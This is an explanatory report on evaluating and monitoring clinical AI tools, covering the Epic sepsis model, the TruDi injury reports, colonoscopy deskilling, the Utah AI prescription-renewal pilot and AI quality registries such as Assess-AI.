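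The largest field study of language-model advice, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), covered 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked the record as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it found a problem. Clinicians could ignore the signal. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records without being told which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

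This is encouraging, because the study tested the tool in ordinary clinics with real patients. But the reviewers judged care from the written record, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make the care look better than it was. Patients whose clinicians used the tool were about as likely as other patients to say later that they felt better. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI. Most of the clinicians were not physicians, so the tool had more errors to catch than it might have in a large teaching hospital.

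### AI in the operating room

Surgeons have much less evidence to rely on. The OR Black Box records video, sound and other data during operations and uses AI to analyze them. For a January 2026 paper in *JAMA Surgery*, Thornton and colleagues interviewed 30 surgeons and 17 people in charge of introducing the system at three large academic centers. HCPLive's *Bringing AI to the OR* reports that 57% of the surgeons were neutral about it, 37% were positive and 7% were negative.

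Surgeons had expected more from the AI. It needed a lot more training before it was usable, getting data on their own cases was slow and difficult, and it predicted complications poorly. Courtney Balentine, one of the researchers, told HCPLive that many surgeons assumed that because the system was AI "it must do everything". The study measured opinions at three hospitals and cannot show whether the system made operations safer. It does suggest that surgeons were less enthusiastic about this technology than they had been about keyhole surgery, perhaps because they saw no benefit from it on the first day.

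Other AI for surgery is mostly at an earlier stage. In *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues found 19 studies that had tested prediction software on patients during treatment, including eight randomized trials. In 11 of the 19 studies, the software predicted low blood pressure. The researchers measured how long the pressure stayed low, which is easier to study than the complications that may follow. Few of the programs were in routine use.

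Programs that interpret surgical video could one day help prevent bile duct injury. Of the 113 studies in the review *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (2026), 47 covered keyhole gallbladder removal. Some programs point out the ducts on the screen, and others check whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety. These are sensible targets because most injuries begin with a surgeon mistaking one duct for another.

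But only 13 of the 113 studies tested a program during live operations, and the largest of these covered 51 patients. Even if none of the 51 were injured, the true injury rate could be nearly 6%, by the rule of three. Five of the live studies were silent trials, in which the surgeons could not see the program's output. The review also found that expert surgeons sometimes disagreed when they labeled the anatomy in the training videos. A program that learns from those labels may be least reliable when the anatomy is hard to identify, which is when a surgeon most needs help.

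### The Epic sepsis model

One well-documented failure of a widely used clinical AI involved a model that hundreds of American hospitals could run inside Epic's record system. It scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which every hour of delay matters. Epic had developed the model itself and published little about how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and chance alone would give 50%.

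Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. At the hospital's chosen setting, the model raised an alert in 181 stays, and 22 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 44 sepsis cases. A nurse or doctor answering the alerts would have found sepsis about one time in eight, and could have started to ignore the alerts.

The study did not identify any deaths caused by the model. Doctors recognized many of the cases it missed. The more likely harm is that hospitals spent staff time on false alarms and believed they had a safeguard that mostly did not work.

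Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes were reasonable, but by making them Epic conceded that a single model had not suited every hospital.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, later found part of the reason for the poor results. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time using scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It seems to have relied on tests and drugs that doctors ordered because they were already worried, so its warnings mostly came after those worries began. A model can therefore score well on past records and still be nearly useless when a doctor needs it.

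A university hospital discovered the failure because it had the data, the statisticians and the will to check. Most hospitals using the model could not have done the same study, and none was required to. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the sepsis model among cases in which nobody had clear responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI.

### Recalls and a surgical navigation system

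In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of 950 authorized AI devices had been recalled a total of 182 times. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a reprint of the Reuters investigation, 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The researchers put this at about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules.

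A recall can be a software correction that the manufacturer sends out remotely, so it does not mean that anyone was hurt. A company that monitors its product closely may also issue more recalls than one that does not. The timing of recalls is more worrying than their number, because testing on patients beforehand could often have found the faults that appear within months.

The Reuters reporters also looked at injuries, and their main case was TruDi, a system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software and called this "a leap forward". By then TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Over the next four years the FDA received reports of at least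 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. In most of the injury reports, the system had allegedly shown the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued, and one alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the company added AI. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link. Acclarent denies the allegations, and the cases were still open when Reuters published its findings in February 2026.

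The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody has published how many operations surgeons did with TruDi in either period. The same gap made MAUDE reports on surgical robots hard to interpret. If sales grew quickly after 2021, part of the increase would have happened without the AI. It is also unclear how the AI could have caused these errors. Acclarent described its machine learning as identifying parts of the anatomy and plotting a path between two points, whereas the injury reports mostly concern where the instrument was. The two strokes followed operations by the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, so they are not two independent signs of a fault. The device could still be at fault, and a ninefold rise in reports is a good reason to investigate. Acclarent is in the best position to supply the number of operations.

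Reuters found 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI devices. At least 115 mentioned problems with software or algorithms. According to one, a prenatal ultrasound program had labeled fetal body parts wrongly. That report did not mention any harm to patients, and the manufacturer said it did not indicate a safety issue. According to another 16, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed those episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one.

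### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

AI may also harm patients it never examines, if their doctors have come to depend on it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived.

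Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If they had become used to waiting for the AI to highlight possible adenomas, they may have been searching less carefully on their own.

The difference is probably too large to be chance, but the study was not randomized, and the patients may have changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, even though randomized trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation seems at least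 as likely over three months. A fair test would randomize doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how often each group finds adenomas without it.

Loss of skill would matter most when the software fails or a doctor moves to a hospital that lacks it. Surgeons who trained on keyhole gallbladder removal already face a similar problem, because they have done few open operations but must switch to one in the hardest cases. Hospital leaders have begun to worry too. HealthLeaders quoted Michael Fiorina, a chief medical officer, asking "Where is the critical thinking?" at a 2025 or 2026 meeting about AI that included roughly 15 health systems.

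### Why hospitals adopted it

In 1990 a surgeon who did not offer keyhole gallbladder removal could expect to lose patients to one who did. Hospitals face much less of this pressure to adopt clinical AI, because patients rarely know which software reads their scans and seldom choose a hospital for it. Patients have taken up chatbots on their own, and doctors told Reuters that many now use them to diagnose themselves or dispute medical advice. But not all patients welcomed the products hospitals bought for them, as the abandoned ones in Bruce's report show.

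Staff shortages drive adoption far more now than they did when surgeons took up keyhole surgery, which took longer than open surgery and needed more equipment. Hospitals buy AI largely to save clinicians' time. Breast radiologists are scarce in Sweden, and the MASAI researchers suggested that shortages were a particular reason to adopt AI. Doctors who spend their evenings writing notes want an AI assistant even without advertising. Hospitals can also expect some tools to pay for themselves, and 36% of the leaders in the health-system survey said they used AI for billing and coding.

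A patient who had keyhole gallbladder surgery in 1990 accepted a higher risk of bile duct injury in return for going home days sooner. A note-writing assistant saves the doctor time, but its errors may harm the patient. Patients can still benefit indirectly from a doctor who is less tired and pays more attention to them, but nobody has measured whether that benefit outweighs the harm from errors.

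Companies promote AI much as instrument makers promoted keyhole surgery. One of the TruDi suits alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool". Acclarent disputes this and the rest of the suit. The surgeon in both stroke cases received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. In 1990, U.S. Surgical paid for training courses because every trained surgeon would need instruments. An AI supplier can sell without training anyone first, since a hospital can turn on a model for thousands of patients overnight.

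The people who choose among these products often lack the means to choose well. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, says hospital leaders may be unsure which tools suit their institution or how to evaluate them. In *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold* (Dyrda, 2026), senior doctors and nurses at major health systems said AI spending was outpacing strategic discipline.

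### What some hospitals decline to use

Hospitals have been more cautious about AI that acts without supervision. In a national survey from November 2025, health leaders called such AI risky in high-stakes care and preferred software that supports a clinician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (2025). Carta Healthcare, which released the survey, sells AI services to hospitals and so had an interest in how the subject was presented, but the answers are consistent with what hospitals have done.

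Some health systems have also slowed their adoption of AI or refused particular tools. Technology leaders at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Reid Health were among those who described uses of AI they would not yet accept (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*). Mass General Brigham also monitors how a tool performs in practice before extending it to the whole system (MedCity News, *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*). At South Shore Health in Massachusetts, chief information officer Sam Ash received many requests for new tools and first took stock of what the hospital already had (Becker's Hospital Review, *Why some CIOs are reining in AI*).

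Few general surgeons in 1990 thought they could wait like this. A hospital that declines an AI tool today loses some efficiency but probably few patients, so it is freer to ask for evidence first. But it has less control over its doctors, who can open a chatbot on their own phones whatever the hospital has decided.

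## Staged testing and credentialing applied to clinical AI

A hospital that wants evidence before it adopts an AI tool has to decide what kind of evidence to ask for, and in what order. Surgeons have had a scheme for this since 2009, when Peter McCulloch and other members of the IDEAL group matched each stage of a surgical innovation to a suitable type of study in *The Lancet*. Under their scheme, surgeons don't have to run a randomized trial of an operation that is still changing every month, but 60 good results are not enough to justify general use.

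### IDEAL and its versions for AI

Orthopedic researchers applied the same stages to software in *The Clinical Practice Integration of Artificial Intelligence (CPI-AI) framework* (2024).

| IDEAL stage | New operation | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before use in patients | Laboratory tests | Concept, risks and intended users |
| 1, idea | First patients | Building the model and testing it on stored data |
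| 2a, development | A series of cases, recorded as surgeons do them | Testing on data from other hospitals |
| 2b, exploration | A larger group of patients, or a pilot trial | Silent trial, then limited live use |
| 3, assessment | Randomized trial | Randomized trial |
| 4, long-term study | Watching for rare or late harm | Watching for model drift |

IDEAL is voluntary, so it is hard to measure how often surgeons follow it. Some have followed it, including the investigators who took the X-Bolt, an implant for broken hips, through clinical testing to a large randomized trial. But robotic gallbladder removal spread without a trial large enough to measure bile duct injuries. The FDA cleared the da Vinci robot in 2000, but a version of IDEAL for surgical robots did not appear until 2024. Pedro Ramirez, who led the cervical cancer trial, helped write it.

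AI developers tend to stop after stage 1, and few surgical video programs or authorized AI devices have been tested during patient care. The period when clinicians first act on the software's output is therefore the least studied.

DECIDE-AI, which Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, is a checklist for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support systems. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers who follow it report which version of the software they tested, any changes they made during the study, errors and harms, how far clinicians followed the advice, and how users' performance changed with practice. Tests on stored data reveal little of this. The checklist makes a study more useful to readers, but it does not require a company or hospital to run one.

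Later frameworks cover more of the process. The orthopedic researchers expect developers to test a model at other hospitals before any live use, and to go back a stage if accuracy falls. The researchers distinguish two causes of model drift. In data drift, the patients or equipment change, as when a hospital buys new X-ray machines. In concept drift, clinicians change how they define the outcome the model predicts, for example by waiting longer before they declare that a fracture has failed to heal.

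In *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues focus on the first days of use. They interviewed operating-room staff about a program that marks safe and unsafe places to cut during keyhole gallbladder removal. Nurses expected to set up the equipment and fix it when it failed, and one wanted someone from the company or research team in the room the first few times. A surgeon worried that false reassurance from the program might lead to a bile duct injury.

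### Who has the learning curve

Surgeons and their teams improve with experience. Clinicians who use AI, and their hospital's workflow, can improve in the same way, but the model usually keeps making the same kinds of error unless its developer changes it.

Clinicians have to learn when to trust a model's output, and the hospital has to learn how to use it, for example what sepsis score should trigger an alert and who should respond. Training and practice help with both, but they cannot fix a model that is too inaccurate to be useful. A hospital that blames early failures on inexperienced staff may keep such a model for too long.

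An update can restart the clinicians' learning curve, even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose a program for reading mammograms misses 10 cancers in every 100, nearly all in dense breast tissue. Radiologists have learned to look again at dense tissue, and they find eight of the 10. A new version misses only seven, but these are scattered across tissue types, and the radiologists find two of them. The number of cancers missed by both the program and the radiologists has risen from two to five. It will stay higher until the radiologists learn the new pattern, if there is one.

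### Change control plans

The FDA's predetermined change control plans cover updates to the software itself. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a program that finds lung nodules so that it works with a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the test scans and the pass mark. If the new version did not reach it, the company could not release that version under the plan.

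Agreeing on the pass mark in advance prevents the company from choosing one after it has seen the results. Congress also required that a later device use only the original version as its predicate, not a version changed under the plan, so these updates cannot lengthen the chain of small changes that 510(k) allows.

The plans mostly test the software, so they do little about the clinicians' learning curve. A hospital also can't use them to predict how an update will perform on its own patients, and they don't apply to software outside device review, which includes many of the models in record systems. A hospital could partly fill this gap by running the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks before switching, with the new version's output hidden from clinicians.

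### Silent trials instead of the animal laboratory

Surgeons learning keyhole gallbladder removal practiced on pigs, which spared patients some of the surgeons' first mistakes. The nearest equivalent for AI is a silent trial, in which a hospital runs the software on its own patients as they arrive, hides the output from clinicians, and later compares it with what happened. In one respect this is better than practicing on animals, because it tests the software on the patients it is meant for without affecting their care.

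Epic's sepsis model seems to have given most of its warnings after doctors were already worried, so a silent trial should count only warnings that come early enough to be useful. The trial is also best done before launch, because once doctors act on alerts, an alert that prevented sepsis looks like a false alarm.

Unlike an animal laboratory, a silent trial gives clinicians no practice. It also cannot show whether nurses will start to ignore an alarm that is wrong seven times out of eight, or whether doctors will search less carefully because they expect the software to help. Answering those questions requires a period of limited live use.

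Whether a small hospital has enough patients to test AI locally depends on how common the condition is. At the University of Michigan, about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis, and a sepsis model caught a third of these cases. If a small hospital collected 100 cases and got the same result, it could estimate that the model catches between 25% and 43% of cases, which is enough to show that it misses most of them. Collecting those cases would take about 1,500 stays, or nine months at 2,000 admissions a year. For a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, collecting 100 cases would take 50 years.

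Even for sepsis, the small hospital may have nobody who can run the study. Hospitals with similar patients and the same record system could share one silent trial, or rely on one run by a larger hospital nearby. They would lose some of the local information that makes a silent trial worth doing, so each would still need a short check that the software reads that hospital's data correctly.

### Reviewing early outputs instead of proctoring

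A proctor can prevent harm in a surgeon's first cases and also helps the surgeon improve. A clinician who checks an AI system's early outputs can prevent harm too, but the corrections don't improve a fixed model, so the risk is as high when the checking stops as when it began. The early cases only provide a sample for estimating the model's error rate.

Reviewing a model takes much less work than supervising surgeons. Ten supervised cases for each of the 15,000 American surgeons who learned keyhole gallbladder removal would have meant 150,000 supervised operations. Every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses, so one large review can cover every copy until the next update, although local differences still need checking. Regulators can therefore reasonably ask for the thousands of reviewed cases they need to detect rare errors. By the rule of three, 250 cases without a serious error are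 consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.2%, and 1,250 cases with a rate of up to 0.24%. At 100,000 decisions a year, a rate of 0.24% would mean 240 serious errors.

Human review of AI output catches errors only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%. Reviewers could avoid much of this influence by recording their own decision before they see the software's, though that takes longer. A hospital could also insert known errors into the outputs to check that reviewers catch them.

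### Permission for one use at one site

A hospital can grant an AI tool something like a surgeon's privileges, limited to one use, one group of patients and one site. In both cases, the limits are needed because good results in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, a program might catch 90% of strokes on head scans and wrongly flag 5% of scans without one. In an emergency department where 10% of scans show a stroke, two thirds of its alarms would be real, but in a clinic where 0.5% do, only about one in 12 would be.

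The permission should also name a version of the software, because a supplier may update a model several times a year, while hospitals usually renew surgeons' privileges every two or three years. A hospital can't easily limit a general chatbot to one use, especially if doctors open it on their own phones.

Two voluntary schemes give hospitals guidance on organizing these decisions. In June 2024 the American College of Radiology launched ARCH-AI, which recognizes radiology facilities that manage AI well. To qualify, a facility needs a governance group and an inventory of its AI tools. It must also review products before choosing them, document what they are for and how staff learn to use them, and monitor their performance.

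The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published broader guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The two organizations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. If the Joint Commission made the guidance a condition of accreditation, it could have much more influence than SAGES had in 1990, because hospitals can use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare.

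Both schemes deal mainly with the hospital's procedures. Neither sets a minimum accuracy or a number of cases to review, whereas New York's 1992 order gave hospital committees specific numbers to check. Both schemes also let the hospital judge its own purchase, much as doctors who wanted to do keyhole surgery sat on the committees that approved it. An AI committee may include the executives who chose the supplier, and may have only the supplier's figures to rely on. An outside evaluator could help if the supplier does not choose the evaluator or control what it publishes.

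### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has come close to proctoring an AI system. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025, the state signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic that can be extended once, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

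Patients prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The agreement covered 192 drugs, and the state has since removed one.

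| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Spread across 192 drugs, 250 patients is little more than one per drug, and the list includes blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter rule of 250 reviewed decisions in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 decisions across the nine classes listed in the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase in which the company will check only 10% of cases. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, that would be 100 reviews, and even if they found no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%.

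The pilot was still in phase 1 in August 2026. In its first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the figure to 97%, so the second physician approved about two thirds of the disputed renewals. This method could only raise the figure, because second physicians didn't check the renewals that the first ones had approved, and they would probably have rejected some.

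Physicians thought the software was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them for clinical reasons. State officials welcomed this caution, according to TechTarget.

The results have two bigger problems. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal using the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a patient's dizziness, for example, the reviewer might never learn of it. A proctor in an operating room sees the same anatomy as the surgeon and can notice what the surgeon has missed. To provide a similar check, physicians would have to interview some patients themselves.

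The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states in its status report, after about three months, that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to rate the disagreements between its software and the physicians, and rated none above minor to moderate risk. Outside testers had found ways a determined user might exploit the system, but officials thought its safeguards protected typical users.

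The agreement sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. For a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% physician agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short, but doctors might too, since physicians agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. A fairer test would mix AI renewals with ordinary ones from doctors' offices and have reviewers judge them without knowing which were which.

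The agreement also does not require Doctronic to repeat the review after an update. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because it had been so cautious. That may be sensible, but the physicians would not have reviewed the tuned version. If the state lets the count continue after an update, patients in phase 3 could depend on software that few or none of the first 250 patients used.

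In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after it began, and they argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory.

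The board described how refills should work, but Doctronic argues in its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the software may already be more thorough than usual practice. But a doctor's office normally has the patient's record, and Doctronic may not. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), state officials considered whether to require access to the record, and the later slides list better record access among the improvements to the pilot.

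The American College of Physicians opposed any move to autonomous prescription renewals without independently validated evidence. The FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah expanded the program before the first pilot had produced much evidence. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots, covering refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne. Nolla Health may write the acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). All three pilots could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). They have outside evaluators, which is an improvement on the first pilot. Michelle Mello,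 a professor of health policy and law, had warned of this kind of growth in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, although she considered most of the drugs in the first pilot low risk.

### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given software a medical license. He and other experts quoted in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) want AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, though they do not oppose it. Utah officials have suggested a formal way to apply such standards, in which the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would keep the power to discipline. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorized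 it and the FDA had cleared or approved it.

Licensing has some appeal for software that does many jobs, because regulators cannot run a separate trial of each. A residency would also let the system gain independence in stages. Mukherjee, De Simone and Mayol (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond adoption* that autonomous AI in surgery should be validated and revalidated like human surgeons.

The comparison with doctors is weakest at the examination. Medical boards test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and assume that someone who passes can handle related problems sensibly. A model can pass the same examination and still make a mistake that no doctor would. A license would also cover every copy of the model, so one undetected weakness could affect patients across a state at once. The company would face the threat of losing the license, which may or may not deter it as much as it deters a doctor.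 Because models are updated, the state would have to license a specific version for specific tasks. Such a license would resemble a hospital privilege, except that the state, which is not the buyer, would grant it.

### What patients lose by waiting

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting it. If automatic renewals prevented even a small share of these deaths, a long delay would lead to more deaths. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit when it published its status report, because it had left most of the measuring to the later phases.

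Patients can have access to a new technology while it undergoes staged review. Patients in Utah could get their renewals through the service during phase 1, and the burden fell mainly on the physicians who checked them. By contrast, most American colon cancer patients had no access to keyhole surgery for the ten years between the specialists' statement and the first trial results.

A silent trial delays any benefit from the tool. In the Nairobi clinics, clinicians with the AI tool made fewer diagnostic errors, so three months of silent testing would have meant three more months of errors that the tool could have prevented. That delay is reasonable if there is a serious chance that the tool doesn't work, as with the sepsis model. It is harder to justify at a tenth similar hospital after nine have had good results with the same version, and a few weeks of testing would probably be enough there.

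## Registries, incident reports, payment and liability applied to clinical AI

A hospital that has tested an AI tool still needs to know whether the tool keeps working, because the patients, scanners and software will all change. Registries have monitored hip implants and heart valves by recording every operation and following the patients. A registry could monitor AI tools in the same way, but it would need some information that hospitals don't usually keep.

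### What an AI registry has to record

For each case, an AI registry needs the product and its version, a record that the software ran, its output, what the clinician did next, and what happened to the patient.

The software version matters because combined results can obscure a faulty update, just as the average for all hip implants can obscure a bad brand. The registry also has to include cases in which the software raised no alarm, because a registry of alerts alone would have contained none of the many sepsis cases that Epic's model missed.

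The clinician's response shows whether an error was caught or reached the patient. If a program misses bleeding on a brain scan but the radiologist sees it, the patient may not be harmed. The patient's outcome can show who was right when the software and the clinician disagreed, and can reveal cases where they agreed but were both wrong.

Software can automatically log its version, each use and each output. The clinician's actions and the patient's outcome are in the patient's record, if they are recorded at all.

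### Why patient records often leave AI out

Clinicians usually adopt the AI's work as their own. When a doctor signs a note that an AI assistant drafted, a later reader can't tell which sentences came from the software. KevinMD (2026), a website of doctors' opinion pieces, describes a similar problem with suggested diagnoses. The model generates the reasoning and the vendor disclaims responsibility for it, but the clinician's signature makes it part of the medical record.

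Some AI tools produce no text for a doctor to sign. A program that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list changes how soon each patient gets a result, but the radiologist has no reason to mention the program in the report. A doctor who consults a chatbot on a personal phone may leave no trace in the hospital's systems. In March 2026, Medical Economics (2026) advised medical practices to adopt clear protocols for recording AI use in patients' charts, which suggests many had none.

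Billing records are a poor way to track harm from clinical AI because they seldom show which patients were treated with an AI tool. Medicare's bills did show which patients had robotic gallbladder surgery, so researchers could use them to find the extra bile duct injuries. But only a few billing codes explicitly cover AI, Alomar and Laplante report in *Incentivizing Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*.

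Asking clinicians to write down every use of an AI tool would add to the paperwork that many of these tools are meant to reduce. The record system could instead log the product, version and time automatically, though it would still miss chatbots that doctors use on their phones.

### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched Assess-AI in November 2024 and describes it as the world's first AI quality registry. It covers at least 12 uses of AI, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and neck fractures, according to ACR (2026).

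According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each hospital sends the registry the AI's result, details of the scan, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiologist's report, after removing information that could identify the patient. A commercial language model then extracts the radiologist's finding from the report, such as whether there was bleeding in the brain. The registry compares that finding with the AI's result and calculates how often the two agree. The hospital can compare its rate with the national figure and with similar hospitals, and can investigate disagreements locally.

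| What a registry needs | What Assess-AI collects |
|---|---|
| Product and version | AI product, software version and scanner details |
| Each use | Cases from participating sites, for the supported uses |
| Output | The AI's result |
| Clinician's response | The radiologist's final report |
| Patient's outcome | Not among the listed data |

Neither ACR's 2026 announcement nor the FAQs give the number of enrolled hospitals or report any findings, so it is not yet possible to judge whether the registry has caught a failing product.

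Assess-AI measures agreement between the AI's result and the radiologist's report because nobody knows the right answer when the scan is read. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, accepts the radiologist's final report as a substitute for the right answer for this reason. The report is a poor substitute if the radiologist has seen the AI's result and been swayed by it.

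Suppose 100 patients have bleeding in the brain. The software finds 90 of them, and the radiologists confirm those 90 and find nine of the ten that the software missed. The registry will record nine disagreements among 99 reported bleeds. If the radiologists come to trust the software and find only five of the ten, the registry will record five disagreements among 95 reported bleeds. The software's apparent miss rate will fall from 9% to 5%, while the number of patients whose bleeding everybody missed will rise from one to five.

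A hospital could correct for this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's result. It could also check patients' later diagnoses, but that is hard to do nationally because the only protected health information the Assess-AI registry requires is the date of the scan. This limits the damage from a data breach, but without a patient identifier the registry can't easily tell when a patient goes to another hospital a week later. The Australian hip registry was useful because it could connect an implant with a later operation. Hospitals could do some of this matching themselves and submit only the result, although they would miss patients who went elsewhere.

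The published fees range from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus a one-time $500 to register. Investigating the disagreements may cost more. If 5% of 10,000 scans produced a disagreement and each took ten minutes to check, a hospital would spend about 83 hours on them.

Most of the other databases that people call AI registries are product catalogs. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes one from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists that gives basic details of each product and where hospitals in the UK use it. It also describes a more limited directory for eye care. A commercial register covers radiology products in the EU and the United States. These catalogs help hospitals choose what to buy and could help regulators find hospitals using a faulty product, but they do not record what happens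 to patients.

### What twenty hospitals can learn together

Suppose a hospital uses a tool 500 times before the supplier updates it, and nobody sees any harm. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6%. The update restarts the count, so the hospital may never learn much more on its own. If twenty hospitals each use the same version 500 times and see no harm, the upper limit for their combined 10,000 uses falls to 0.03%.

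That limit applies to the average across the twenty hospitals. Suppose the tool is harmless at 19 of them but injures 0.6% of patients at the twentieth, where an unusual scanner causes it to make errors. The expected number of injuries is three, the same as if every hospital had a rate of 0.03%. A pooled record with no injuries is therefore as compatible with one dangerous hospital, where patients face 20 times the average risk, as with a low risk everywhere.

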